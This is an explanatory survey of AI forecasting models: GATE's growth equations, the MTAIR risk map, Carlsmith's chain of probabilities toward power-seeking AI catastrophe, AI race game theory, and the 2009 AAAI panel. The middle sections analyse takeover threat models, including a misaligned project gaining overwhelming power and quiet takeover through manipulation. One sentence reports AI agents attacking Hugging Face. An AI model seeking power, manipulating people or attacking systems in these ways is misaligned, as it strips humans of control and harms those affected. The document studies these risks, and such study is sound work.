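Few of the economic forecasts can be scored yet. The policy forecasts come due at the end of 2026. Karger and colleagues report that economists gave their favourite policy, retraining, only a 10% chance of adoption by then. The growth forecasts for 2025–2029 can't be scored until 2030. The median economist forecast 3.3% growth for those years if AI progress is rapid, compared with 2.5% overall. Ordinary recessions and booms can easily move a five-year average by 0.8 points, so even if everyone agrees by 2030 that AI progress was rapid, the growth figures alone may not show who understood its effects.

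## GATE, a model joining AI development to the economy

Surveys show how much people's growth forecasts differ, but not how each person gets from AI progress to growth. Researchers building an integrated assessment model have to write such links as equations. The approach comes from climate economics, where people have argued about it for decades. In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI released an integrated assessment model for AI called GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model.

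### The climate precedent

The economist William Nordhaus built DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, in the early 1990s and later won a Nobel prize for this line of work. In the model's economic module, labour, capital and technology produce output, and producing it emits carbon dioxide. A second module tracks how much of the gas stays in the air, and a third turns that into a temperature. A damage function turns the temperature into lost output, which leaves less money to invest or spend on cutting emissions. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) describes the damage function as the part that closes the loop.

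In the 2023 version of DICE, the damage function is

share of output lost = 0.003467 × (warming in °C)²

Warming of 3°C therefore costs about 3.1% of output, and warming of 6°C costs about 12.5%.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 that such functions had no real basis in theory or data. Nobody has seen an economy in a world 6°C warmer, so the modelers had to pick a curve, and their choice greatly affects the model's recommended spending on emissions cuts. Pindyck also objected that the models provided almost no information about a climate catastrophe, and that their exact outputs gave an illusion of precision. He later proposed asking experts directly about extreme outcomes.

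Defenders such as the modeler John Weyant replied that these models are most useful for working out what follows from stated assumptions. Others pointed out that governments need some estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and that officials who guess without a model make the same assumptions but leave them unstated. In the 2016 version of DICE, 3°C of warming reduced output by about 2%, a figure that rose by half in seven years. Modelers can take this revision as proof that they respond to evidence, while Pindyck's supporters can point to how much a central number in the model changed.

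### From investment to effective compute

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, set out the AI model in three modules. The first turns money into "effective compute". Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform. Effective compute also counts better software, so if a new algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double:

C = Q × S

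Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. Erdil and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. They use effective compute as their single measure of progress because AI performance has improved quite predictably as developers have used more of it.

Money can raise effective compute by buying chips or by paying for research on better chips or better software. Better software improves every existing chip, while better hardware helps only chips bought afterwards. About 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

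Both kinds of research follow the same rule. For software it is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

where R is yearly research spending and θ is a constant that fits the rule to current progress. With the default values (λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32), doubling the spending raises the growth rate by about 10%, for example from 70% a year to 77%. Each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 20%, because the easiest ideas go first. Growth also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling. The paper is inconsistent about the ceiling for software, giving a default of 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another.

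Buying chips quickly costs more, since factories and their specialised equipment take years to build. If x is the amount of compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the normal price by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

Adding half the existing stock of chips in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price per chip. Adding the equivalent of the whole stock costs 10 times the normal price per chip, and adding twice the existing stock costs 39 times.

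### From effective compute to automated tasks

The second module arranges all the work in the economy in a line, from the tasks that are easiest to automate to the hardest. How far along the line AI can go depends on the effective compute used to train the largest model. At the start, AI can do 10% of tasks. That share stays flat until effective training compute reaches a threshold of about 10^30.6 operations, and then rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

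share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) / 5.9

Each tenfold increase thus automates about another 15% of tasks, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 operations. That figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the requirement by comparing AI training with the human brain and with evolution. Users can set this requirement anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41, a 100-million-fold range.

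An AI system can also do harder tasks if it runs for longer. In GATE's default settings, running a model with up to 100,000 times as much compute has the same effect as increasing its training compute roughly 300-fold. With this gain, the largest training run of early 2025 would have to grow about 230-fold to reach the threshold.

The model's starting stock of chips can perform 200 times as many operations in a year as that training run used. In GATE, a single planner controls all the chips. It can use nearly all of them to train one system and come close to the threshold almost at once, which no real company could do.

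In GATE, compute that is not training AI can run "digital workers". Replacing one human worker takes 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The starting stock of compute could therefore run 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

### From automated tasks to output

The third module is a fairly standard growth model. It combines the labour on all tasks into one quantity, L, and then combines that with capital, K:

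L = (average of Lᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

Lᵢ is the labour on task i from people and AI together, Y is output, and A is the level of other technology, which stays constant. The parameter ρ describes how well more of one task can make up for less of another. GATE allows only negative values, so the tasks complement each other. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses but no more nurses can treat only slightly more patients. Economists call this drag on output the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

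Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks with one worker on each, and AI then supplies 100 workers to each of five tasks. The table shows how many times larger output becomes if capital stays the same. The model's default value of ρ is −0.65, and its minimum is −5.

| What changes | Output, ρ = −0.65 | Output, ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour on five tasks, people stay where they are | 1.9 | 1.1 |
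| The same, but people move to the other five tasks | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 times the labour on all ten tasks | 20 | 20 |

In the first row, raising AI labour from 100 times to a million times would increase output only from 1.9 to 2.0, because the five tasks without AI limit the total. With ρ at −5, even a hundredfold increase in labour on half of all tasks adds less than 10% to output.

But an economy that becomes 2.9 times as large has still changed a great deal. Output grows by about 24% a year if this takes five years, and by 3.6% a year, which is close to normal, if it takes 30. Bottlenecks limit the total gain at each stage of automation, but annual growth also depends on how quickly AI advances from one stage to the next.

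The planner divides economic output between consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and ordinary capital, so some of that output funds further AI development. The planner wants the highest lifetime well-being for an average household and, in the default version, knows exactly how automation will unfold, so it invests heavily in AI years before the investment pays off.

### Growth of 23% in 2027

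With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin highlighted this number in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast, and both put the chance of such growth at around one in a thousand. Potlogea and Ho, who helped build GATE, confirm the number in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) and call it "far too aggressive to be plausible".

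World growth has recently averaged about 3% a year. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% for 2026. To match the default result, growth would have to rise about sevenfold from one year to the next.

The investment figures in GATE's default simulation are already too high. The simulation has the world spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of global output. Erdil and colleagues estimate that actual spending on AI hardware in 2024 was around $200 billion, less than a hundredth as much.

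Epoch AI tells users of the online version that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not the organisation's own forecasts. It recommends GATE for studying general patterns and describes the exact numbers as much less reliable. The climate modelers defended DICE in much the same way. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, lists three general patterns: very large early investment, enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average during automation.

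Potlogea and Ho suggest that the investment gap may mean the world is investing too little in AI, since full automation could capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn each year. They also admit that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Errors in GATE seem more likely to explain most of the gap. Its planner spends $25 trillion because automation pays off very soon in the model, and Potlogea and Ho themselves find growth that fast implausible.

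### Which assumptions matter most

GATE has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. The table shows the effects of changing some of the important ones.

| Assumption | Default (range) | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for full automation | 10^36.5 (10^33 to 10^41) | At the most pessimistic settings Benzell could enter, growth still reached 10% in 2030 |
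| Width of the automation range, as a share of the distance from early 2025 training runs to full automation | 55% (40% to 80%) | At 40%, the growth surge starts in 2028 instead of 2027 |
| How well tasks replace each other (ρ) | −0.65 (−5 to −0.2) | Much stronger bottlenecks usually still leave a large acceleration |
| Steepness of the cost of buying chips quickly | 4 (3 to 5) | Doubling the stock in a year costs 4 times the normal price at 3, 10 times at 4 and 24 times at 5 |
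| Investor uncertainty and spillovers from research | Off | Turning both on cuts AI investment in 2025 from 24% of output to about 15% |

The last row refers to optional add-ons, which Epoch AI introduced to make the results less extreme. The first makes the planner count only part of the benefit of research, as a company does when competitors copy its ideas. The second makes the planner account for the risk that automation stalls, for example at 30% of tasks. A third keeps workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs.

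Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the default version can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. With all three add-ons, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the 20th century. Growth still exceeds 30% at around full automation. They conclude that Baumol effects are weaker than skeptics think.

This is good evidence that bottlenecks alone do not prevent fast growth in a model of this kind, but weaker evidence about the real economy. With the uncertainty add-on, the planner plans for the possibility that automation will stall, but the stall never happens. Erdil and colleagues kept the assumption that AI will eventually be able to do every task because they wanted to study the transition to that point. Someone who expects AI to stall permanently at 60% of tasks would have to change the model's equations.

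Even the starting share of 10% is uncertain. Benzell says on the podcast that he has no idea where it comes from. The paper gives two reasons for it. One is that computing made up about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which matches 10% automation under GATE's own production function. The other is an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that automation had changed about 10% of the content of American work between 1987 and 2017. The first reason depends on the model being right, and neither is based on a direct count of tasks.

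The function that converts compute into automated tasks plays much the same role in GATE as the damage function does in DICE. It joins the two fields and has the least evidence behind it. Fradkin calls the shape of its curve "kind of made up". AI researchers can measure how training compute affects test scores, and economists can measure how labour and capital affect output, but neither group has much data on how many tasks a given amount of compute can automate.

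### Reviews from both fields

In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for treating hardware and software improvements differently, and thought the paper could appear in a good economics journal. His main criticism was that ρ never changes. AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, so the way people and AI complement each other is likely to change during the period the model covers.

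Benzell objected to using a single ρ for the whole economy, which assumes that trimming a hedge and driving a bus complement each other exactly as much as any other pair of tasks. He also argued that machines would have to replace much of today's equipment before they could do physical work, which would take many years. Fradkin listed things that AI could hardly speed up by 2027, such as building houses and running clinical trials.

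Both economists also thought GATE was too pessimistic in holding other technology constant, which means AI can replace workers but never invents a better engine or drug. Erdil and colleagues left such inventions out partly because including them would make growth accelerate without limit under many settings, which the planner's calculation cannot handle.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought instead that the model was too conservative. He spent about three hours on his review and skimmed parts of the paper. He thought the model's assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that is much faster or better than people, for instance at AI research or building chip factories. He found even the fast preset, the 95th percentile scenario, much less aggressive than his median expectation. He also could not tell which of the model's many details made any difference.

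Potlogea and Ho replied in June 2025 that GATE was drawing criticism from both directions. Skeptics said it left out slow adoption, robots and market power, while some AI researchers said it left out the rapid improvement of software by AI itself. Potlogea and Ho concluded that nobody should be nearly certain whether growth will exceed 30% a year this century, and gave probabilities below 1% and above 99% as examples of too much certainty. Most of the criticisms are compatible with this modest conclusion. But opposite criticisms don't show that a model is about right, because some omissions may matter much more than others. Their importance may also change over time, since houses and clinical trials limit growth in 2027, while inventions by AI may matter more in 2040.

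### What GATE leaves out

GATE's largest omission is competition. One planner makes decisions for the whole world, so companies never train similar systems in parallel or hold one back to protect their profits. Benzell suggested dividing the training compute by five to allow for five leading labs, although growth is so fast that this might delay the results by only about a year. The model also leaves out states, so a government can't restrict chip exports to a rival or race against it, though users can approximate some policies by taxing hardware or capping training runs.

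Because GATE has no markets, it also produces no wages, prices or interest rates. Erdil and colleagues regret this because interest rates and share prices reflect expectations, and would have let them test the model before automation happens. The lack of markets also makes a problem with saving harder to see. In the model, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, and Benzell points out that these groups may save very different shares of their income. He would prefer to let users set the saving rate.

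AI causes no harm in GATE. Golub mentions loss of control over weapons, biological dangers and political instability, and notes that if companies ignore such risks, slower development could be better for society. The planner's investment plan doesn't account for these risks, so it is the best one only if AI is safe. Researchers have built separate models of catastrophe and of strategy between rivals.

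Finally, training in GATE needs only compute, so a shortage of data can't limit it. Such shortages are a particular concern for physical tasks, where collecting data is expensive. Erdil and colleagues also cite research showing that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even if software efficiency reached 10,000 and AI systems ran for as long as the model allows, full automation would take about 10^30 physical operations, which is within that range. They planned to add data, markets and AI's effect on general research in later versions.

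### AI inside a climate model

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, took the opposite approach and added AI to the 2023 version of DICE. In their model, AI uses energy, raises economic growth, makes the rest of the economy less carbon-intensive and helps people adapt to a warmer climate. They ran one version in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and another in which its effect resembles that of an industrial revolution.

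If climate policy stays weak, the first kind of AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 and the second adds 0.8°C. The resulting climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second. With the best carbon tax, they cancel less than 4%. Strict climate policy also increases the amount worth investing in AI, because a less damaged economy makes AI more profitable. GATE can't produce these results because it includes a limit on waste heat from computing but leaves out climate damage.

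The comparison also shows how much modelers decide in advance. Growth per person in the industrial-revolution version reaches 4.1% a year in 2100. Ye and colleagues took their two cases from the range of published estimates of AI's economic effects, while Erdil and colleagues started from compute and derived the growth rate from it. Both teams built an integrated assessment model with a planner who invests for the long term, yet their results differ about as much as the views of economists and AI researchers who argue without such a model.

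### Disputes over parameters and over structure

GATE turns some of that argument into disputes about numbers. Someone who expects full automation to need 10^41 operations can enter that value, compare the result with the default, and look for evidence about which value is closer to the truth. As AI systems take on more work, economists can also check whether each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of tasks. People who disagree about whether bottlenecks matter can debate the value of ρ and how easily people change jobs.

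Other disputes are about the model's structure and can't be expressed by changing its parameters. Benzell could not find settings that produced an ordinary future without a takeoff, while Greenblatt suspected that no settings would reproduce his own, much faster expectations. The two disagree with each other far more than either disagrees with Epoch AI.

Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 3.5% annual growth for America even with rapid AI progress, while GATE forecasts 12% for the world with all the brakes on and 40% of tasks automated. To find out why the forecasts differ, researchers could ask those economists what share of tasks they expect AI to do, how fast firms would hand the work over and how strongly the remaining tasks would hold back output. If their answers produced 3.5% growth in GATE, the dispute would be about parameters; otherwise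 it would be about the equations. Golub values explicit equations because they provide "a starting point to argue about".

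## Models that join technical and strategic causes of AI catastrophe

GATE leaves out both harm from AI and rivalry between AI developers. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to connect the two in one model. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. The team reviewed the literature, consulted experts and expanded the diagram into a much larger map.

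### From a literature to a map of cruxes

Each node in the map is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, if advanced AI is only a few years away, it probably requires few further scientific breakthroughs, so an arrow runs from the arrival date to the number of breakthroughs.

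The map groups its nodes into modules, many of which concern "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do.

| Part of the map | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and prior beliefs | What evolution, the brain, human culture and the history of AI suggest about how hard it is to increase intelligence |
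| Paths to HLMI | Seven ways to build it, from current deep learning to copying a brain, and the computing power each needs |
| Takeoff | How fast AI and the economy advance once HLMI exists, and whether one project gets far ahead |
| Alignment research | Whether training produces unintended goals, and whether researchers can prevent or correct this |
| Routes to catastrophe | One misaligned project gains overwhelming power, or people gradually lose control to many AI systems |

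The team could then describe a person's view as a set of answers. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post on the takeoff module, does this for the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an imaginary skeptic.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI that improves AI cause explosive progress? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
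| Will capabilities jump suddenly around HLMI? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy then grow? | Ever faster, almost at once | Ever faster, after doublings of about a year | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
| Will many projects have similar AI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect explosive progress, so evidence for it would not settle their dispute. They should look for evidence about sudden jumps instead. Hanson and the skeptic give the same yes-or-no answers but expect very different economies.

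### One path from the brain to a takeover

Suppose neuroscientists establish that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has much the same structure everywhere. This would suggest that intelligence depends on a fairly simple algorithm, and that AI will still be easy to improve when it is near the human level.

The map uses Bayes' rule to weigh such evidence. In an invented example, the finding is 1.5 times as likely in a world where improvements are easy as in one where they are hard. Even odds that improvements are easy then become 3 to 2, or 60%. Five findings of this strength would give odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88%, if they were independent, but some overlap. For instance, the small size of the human genome is another argument that the brain's design is simple.

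An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting systems speed it up further, is more likely if improvements are easy. In the map, it also requires that there is no ceiling just above human intelligence and that slow physical processes do not hold the research back.

Explosive progress would help a leading project extend its lead before rivals could copy its methods. Unless governments or other institutions stopped it, the project might gain enough power to overcome all opposition. In the map, this outcome is an existential catastrophe if the project's AI is also misaligned.

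Fast progress also makes misalignment more likely, because it leaves less time to notice and correct a system's behaviour. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, one project has a 60% chance of gaining overwhelming power and a 60% chance of having misaligned AI, so the risk of both is 36%. If progress is slow, the chances are 10% and 20%, and the risk is 2%. The overall risk is therefore 19%. Multiplying the average chances, 35% and 40%, would give only 14%, because it ignores that both depend on the speed of progress.

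### Six probabilities in a row

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later publication from the project, quantifies a simpler argument. It starts from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims. Each claim's probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the claims are true.

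The table shows two invented people's answers, with the running product in brackets.

| Claim | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands power and excels at tasks that bring power | 80% (80%) | 60% (60%) |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 90% (72%) | 80% (48%) |
| Building AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building flawed AI that looks attractive | 60% (43%) | 40% (19%) |
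| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 70% (30%) | 50% (10%) |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 60% (18%) | 40% (4%) |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% (17%) | 90% (3.5%) |

Ana and Ben never differ by more than 20 percentage points on a single claim, yet Ana's final probability is five times Ben's. No single claim explains most of the gap. If Ben adopted Ana's answer on the difficulty of alignment, Ben's final probability would rise only from 3.5% to 5.2%.

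Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022.

### Uncertainty about the outcome and variation among experts

Like the analysis of the economic survey, the quantitative model separates each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. For each of the six claims, it fits a probability distribution to the estimates that Open Philanthropy collected from expert reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

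The reviewers' median probability of catastrophe was 9.15%, though some were reluctant to accept the six-part division. In the distribution fitted to their answers, half of the probabilities are below 1% and a tenth are above 15%. The two medians probably differ partly because the model draws the answer to each claim separately. It can combine one reviewer's low answer on alignment with another's high answer on deployment, although a reviewer who is pessimistic about one claim may well be pessimistic about the others.

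In a more extreme example, half of all experts give each of the six claims a 90% probability and the other half give each 10%. The first group's final probability is 53% and the second's is almost zero, so the average is 27%. If a model instead draws each answer separately, the average falls to 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

In general, for two quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the average and cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of x tend to go with high values of y. *A Model-based Approach* acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero, but leaves them out.

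In the model, allowing for uncertainty about each of Carlsmith's six probabilities lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean hardly changes, because a few very high values balance the many low ones. This helps to explain a paradoxical argument by a writer using the name Froolow, that the estimated risk falls when one allows for this uncertainty. The mean is the relevant number for a decision, so being less sure of the probabilities is not a reason to treat the risk as lower.

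Users can also give weight to "outside views", such as the record of past predictions about transformative technology. These views might correct an error that all six estimates share, but users have to choose the weights themselves.

### How rivalry enters

Rivalry affects several parts of these models. In the MTAIR map, a race raises spending on AI. The map assumes that a large government project would have a budget of around 1% of the richest country's GDP, comparable with the Apollo programme. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for other projects to catch up.

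In Carlsmith's chain, competition matters most at deployment, where cautious developers may feel pressure to use a risky system once less cautious rivals do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time and money for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. A change in strategy can therefore make several technical failures more likely at once.

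Game theorists study the race itself. The best-known model is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner's s is the probability that its AI is safe. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e. The "enmity" e ranges from 0, for teams that don't mind who wins, to 1, for teams that consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

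Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of up to

s = Δ / e (but no more than 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.4. Close races between bitter rivals are the most dangerous, even though every team knows a disaster would hurt it too. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

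Racing is not inevitable in later models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Both can pause in equilibrium, and faster safety progress makes this more likely. But an equilibrium in which both firms race exists even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed of AI development.

### Trading growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. In one example, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to use AI and keeps the gains afterward. The example assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption.

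Even with the same technology and the same beliefs about its dangers, the answer depends on how much people value becoming richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years. Survivors then consume 55 times as much, but the chance of extinction reaches 33%. If well-being levels off towards a ceiling, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

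### Why the models are hard to link

Jones needs a yearly risk, which a technical model could in principle supply. Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 is about 0.1% a year if spread evenly, but most of the danger might come in the few years after companies deploy powerful systems. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) separates "state risk", which lasts as long as a society stays in a dangerous state, from "transition risk", which comes from moving to a new state. Stopping early limits state risk much more than transition risk.

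In race models, risk and strategy affect each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players can commit to being always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and in between either can occur. A technical estimate of the risk would therefore change what the players do, which would change the risk. The MTAIR map can't represent this directly because it has no loops.

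A model that advanced year by year could include the loop, as GATE does for investment. But it would need an estimate of how much a year of alignment research increases s, and nobody has good data on that. Race models also usually assume that all the players know the risk, but Carlsmith expects some to deploy dangerous systems because they think the risk is lower than others do.

### Criticisms of long chains

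A chain can understate the risk by leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Participants in a later workshop on the quantitative model noted that rapid social or technological change could end in catastrophe without any AI seeking power. They also thought $1 trillion of damage was an odd intermediate step, since an AI might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Someone who expects a quiet takeover could give that step a low probability and so underestimate the total risk.

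Carlsmith replies to the first point that his report deliberately covers only one kind of catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach* suggests a shorter chain that covers only when AGI will arrive, how hard alignment is, and how likely a takeover would be if AI were misaligned. It also proposes comparing Carlsmith's chain with a model in which survival requires several successes. These are sensible checks, since a large difference between the results would show that the estimate depends on how the modelers framed the question.

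Chains can also overstate the risk. People often treat a warning about what will happen without countermeasures as a prediction, and so underestimate how strongly others will respond.

Another difficulty is that safety measures may not fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask whether alignment techniques share the same weaknesses. If three techniques each fail 10% of the time, all three fail in 0.1% of cases if they are independent, but in 10% if they always fail together. Conditional probabilities can account for this in principle, but people estimating them must imagine that the first two techniques have already failed, and they can easily forget that those failures are evidence about the third.

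Critics can also object that probabilities for unprecedented events are arbitrary. Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in 13 months, and *A Model-based Approach* notes that two experts may answer the same question with 15% and 80%. Carlsmith replies that people already bet on the future through their decisions, even if they never state a number, and that his report is mainly meant to make debate more productive.

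*A Model-based Approach* cites a dispute over old oil platforms off the coast of California as evidence that explicit models can do this. After modelers set out the assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan. But those organisations were choosing what to do with existing structures, and could study much of what they disagreed about. The case supports using models to organise an argument, but it gives little reason to trust a model's estimate of the probability of human extinction.

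### What remained unfinished

The MTAIR team had planned to collect experts' estimates for the whole map and calculate the probability of each outcome. To check first that experts understood the terms in the same way, it designed an exercise in which they would sort cards with AI safety concepts into groups. When it described these plans, the team had tried the exercise only internally. The later model contains only Carlsmith's chain and some outside views, although its developers had hoped to compare several conflicting models in detail. The full map is therefore more useful as a guide to the debate than as a forecast.

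Language models could make such maps much faster to build. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses them to turn written arguments into networks of linked probabilities. The system first extracts the claims and their connections, then adds the probabilities. It converted Carlsmith's argument in minutes instead of weeks, though Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary. Even an accurate conversion would keep any gaps in the original argument.

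*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opposing arguments into labelled premises and looks for where they diverge. In one comparison, Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, says that arguments for existential risk are untestable, while Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI might escape human control. The paper classifies this disagreement as factual. But they could agree on every fact about current AI systems and still disagree about whether a scenario that nobody can safely try out counts as testable.

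## Academic study panels on long-term AI, from Asilomar 2009 to today

A model like Carlsmith's chain shows what follows from a set of assumptions, but a government may also want to know which assumptions most scientists accept. Scientific societies and universities have tried to find this out through study panels, whose members discuss a subject for months and publish a joint report. Unlike respondents in a Delphi study, panel members know who holds which view, and they put their names to the report.

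### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, became president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2007. The following year he set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. In its description of the panel, AAAI mentions the statistician I. J. Good, who had written about an intelligence explosion, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected one to lead to a "singularity". Films had also made the public familiar with the idea of losing control of machines. AAAI wanted scientists to judge which of these worries were realistic and whether AI research needed guidelines.

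The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. Almost all were prominent AI researchers, such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. A few also worked in neighbouring fields, including Margaret Boden in philosophy and cognitive science, Edwina Rissland in law and Greg Cooper in medicine. The panel included no labour economist, political scientist or security scholar, and nobody known for arguing that people were likely to lose control of AI.

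The members split into three subgroups and talked by email and phone for several months. In February 2009, 19 of them met for two days at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

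One subgroup considered the pace of AI and the possible loss of control. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The panelists still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

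Another subgroup dealt with near-term problems, such as privacy, machines that can't explain their reasoning, and the handover of control between machines and people. The third considered legal and ethical questions, including who is liable when an autonomous system causes unexpected harm, and how people respond to machines that seem to have feelings.

### How the panel's judgments have held up

The panel's warnings about nearer problems look accurate today. The second subgroup thought criminals and hostile governments might one day use AI to learn about people and attack them, although Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case in 2009. The third subgroup mentioned machines that choose targets for weapons. Seventeen years later, a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of Horvitz and Selman's panel, listed cybersecurity as a major area of risk and called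 military AI a transformative force in active conflicts, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

The panel's long-term views are harder to assess. People have not lost control of AI on a large scale, so events have not refuted the panel's skepticism. But the interim report gives no probabilities or dates for such a loss of control or for an intelligence explosion, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for its judgment of "low likelihood".

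The reasons for feeling comfortable have weakened, though. It was fair to call AI's progress disappointing in 2009, but three years later a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin and started the current boom. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an estimated speed-up of research at one company would both have been unwelcome news to a public that scientists had just reassured, although the attack was not a large-scale loss of control and the speed-up is not an intelligence explosion.

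Some of the panelists now give the long term more attention. Horvitz, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone, who were all on the 2009 panel, published a list of ten priorities for AI with Vincent Conitzer in 2024, titled *Now, Later, and Lasting*. It describes both the short-term and the long-term implications of AI as critically important.

### Could AI researchers speak for other fields?

Horvitz had intended the panel mainly as a way for the field to reflect on itself, and its membership suited that purpose. AI researchers were also the right people to ask whether a computer could soon design a better computer. But whether people lose control on a large scale also depends on things such as how quickly armies and companies hand decisions over to AI, and whether governments intervene. The panelists had no special knowledge of these, yet one subgroup wanted to reassure the public about the outcome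 as a whole.

The panel's membership may also have affected whose views the panelists thought they were answering. The interim report describes the first subgroup's subject as concerns expressed by lay people and popularised in science fiction, and attributes the radical views to futurists and science-fiction authors. But I. J. Good was a professional statistician, and AAAI's own description of the panel had named his work as one of the reasons to look into the subject. A panel that included a few researchers who took the intelligence explosion seriously could hardly have described it as a concern only of outsiders.

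The panel noticed part of the gap. Its third subgroup recommended working with ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, but as partners in later research.

### A study planned to last a century

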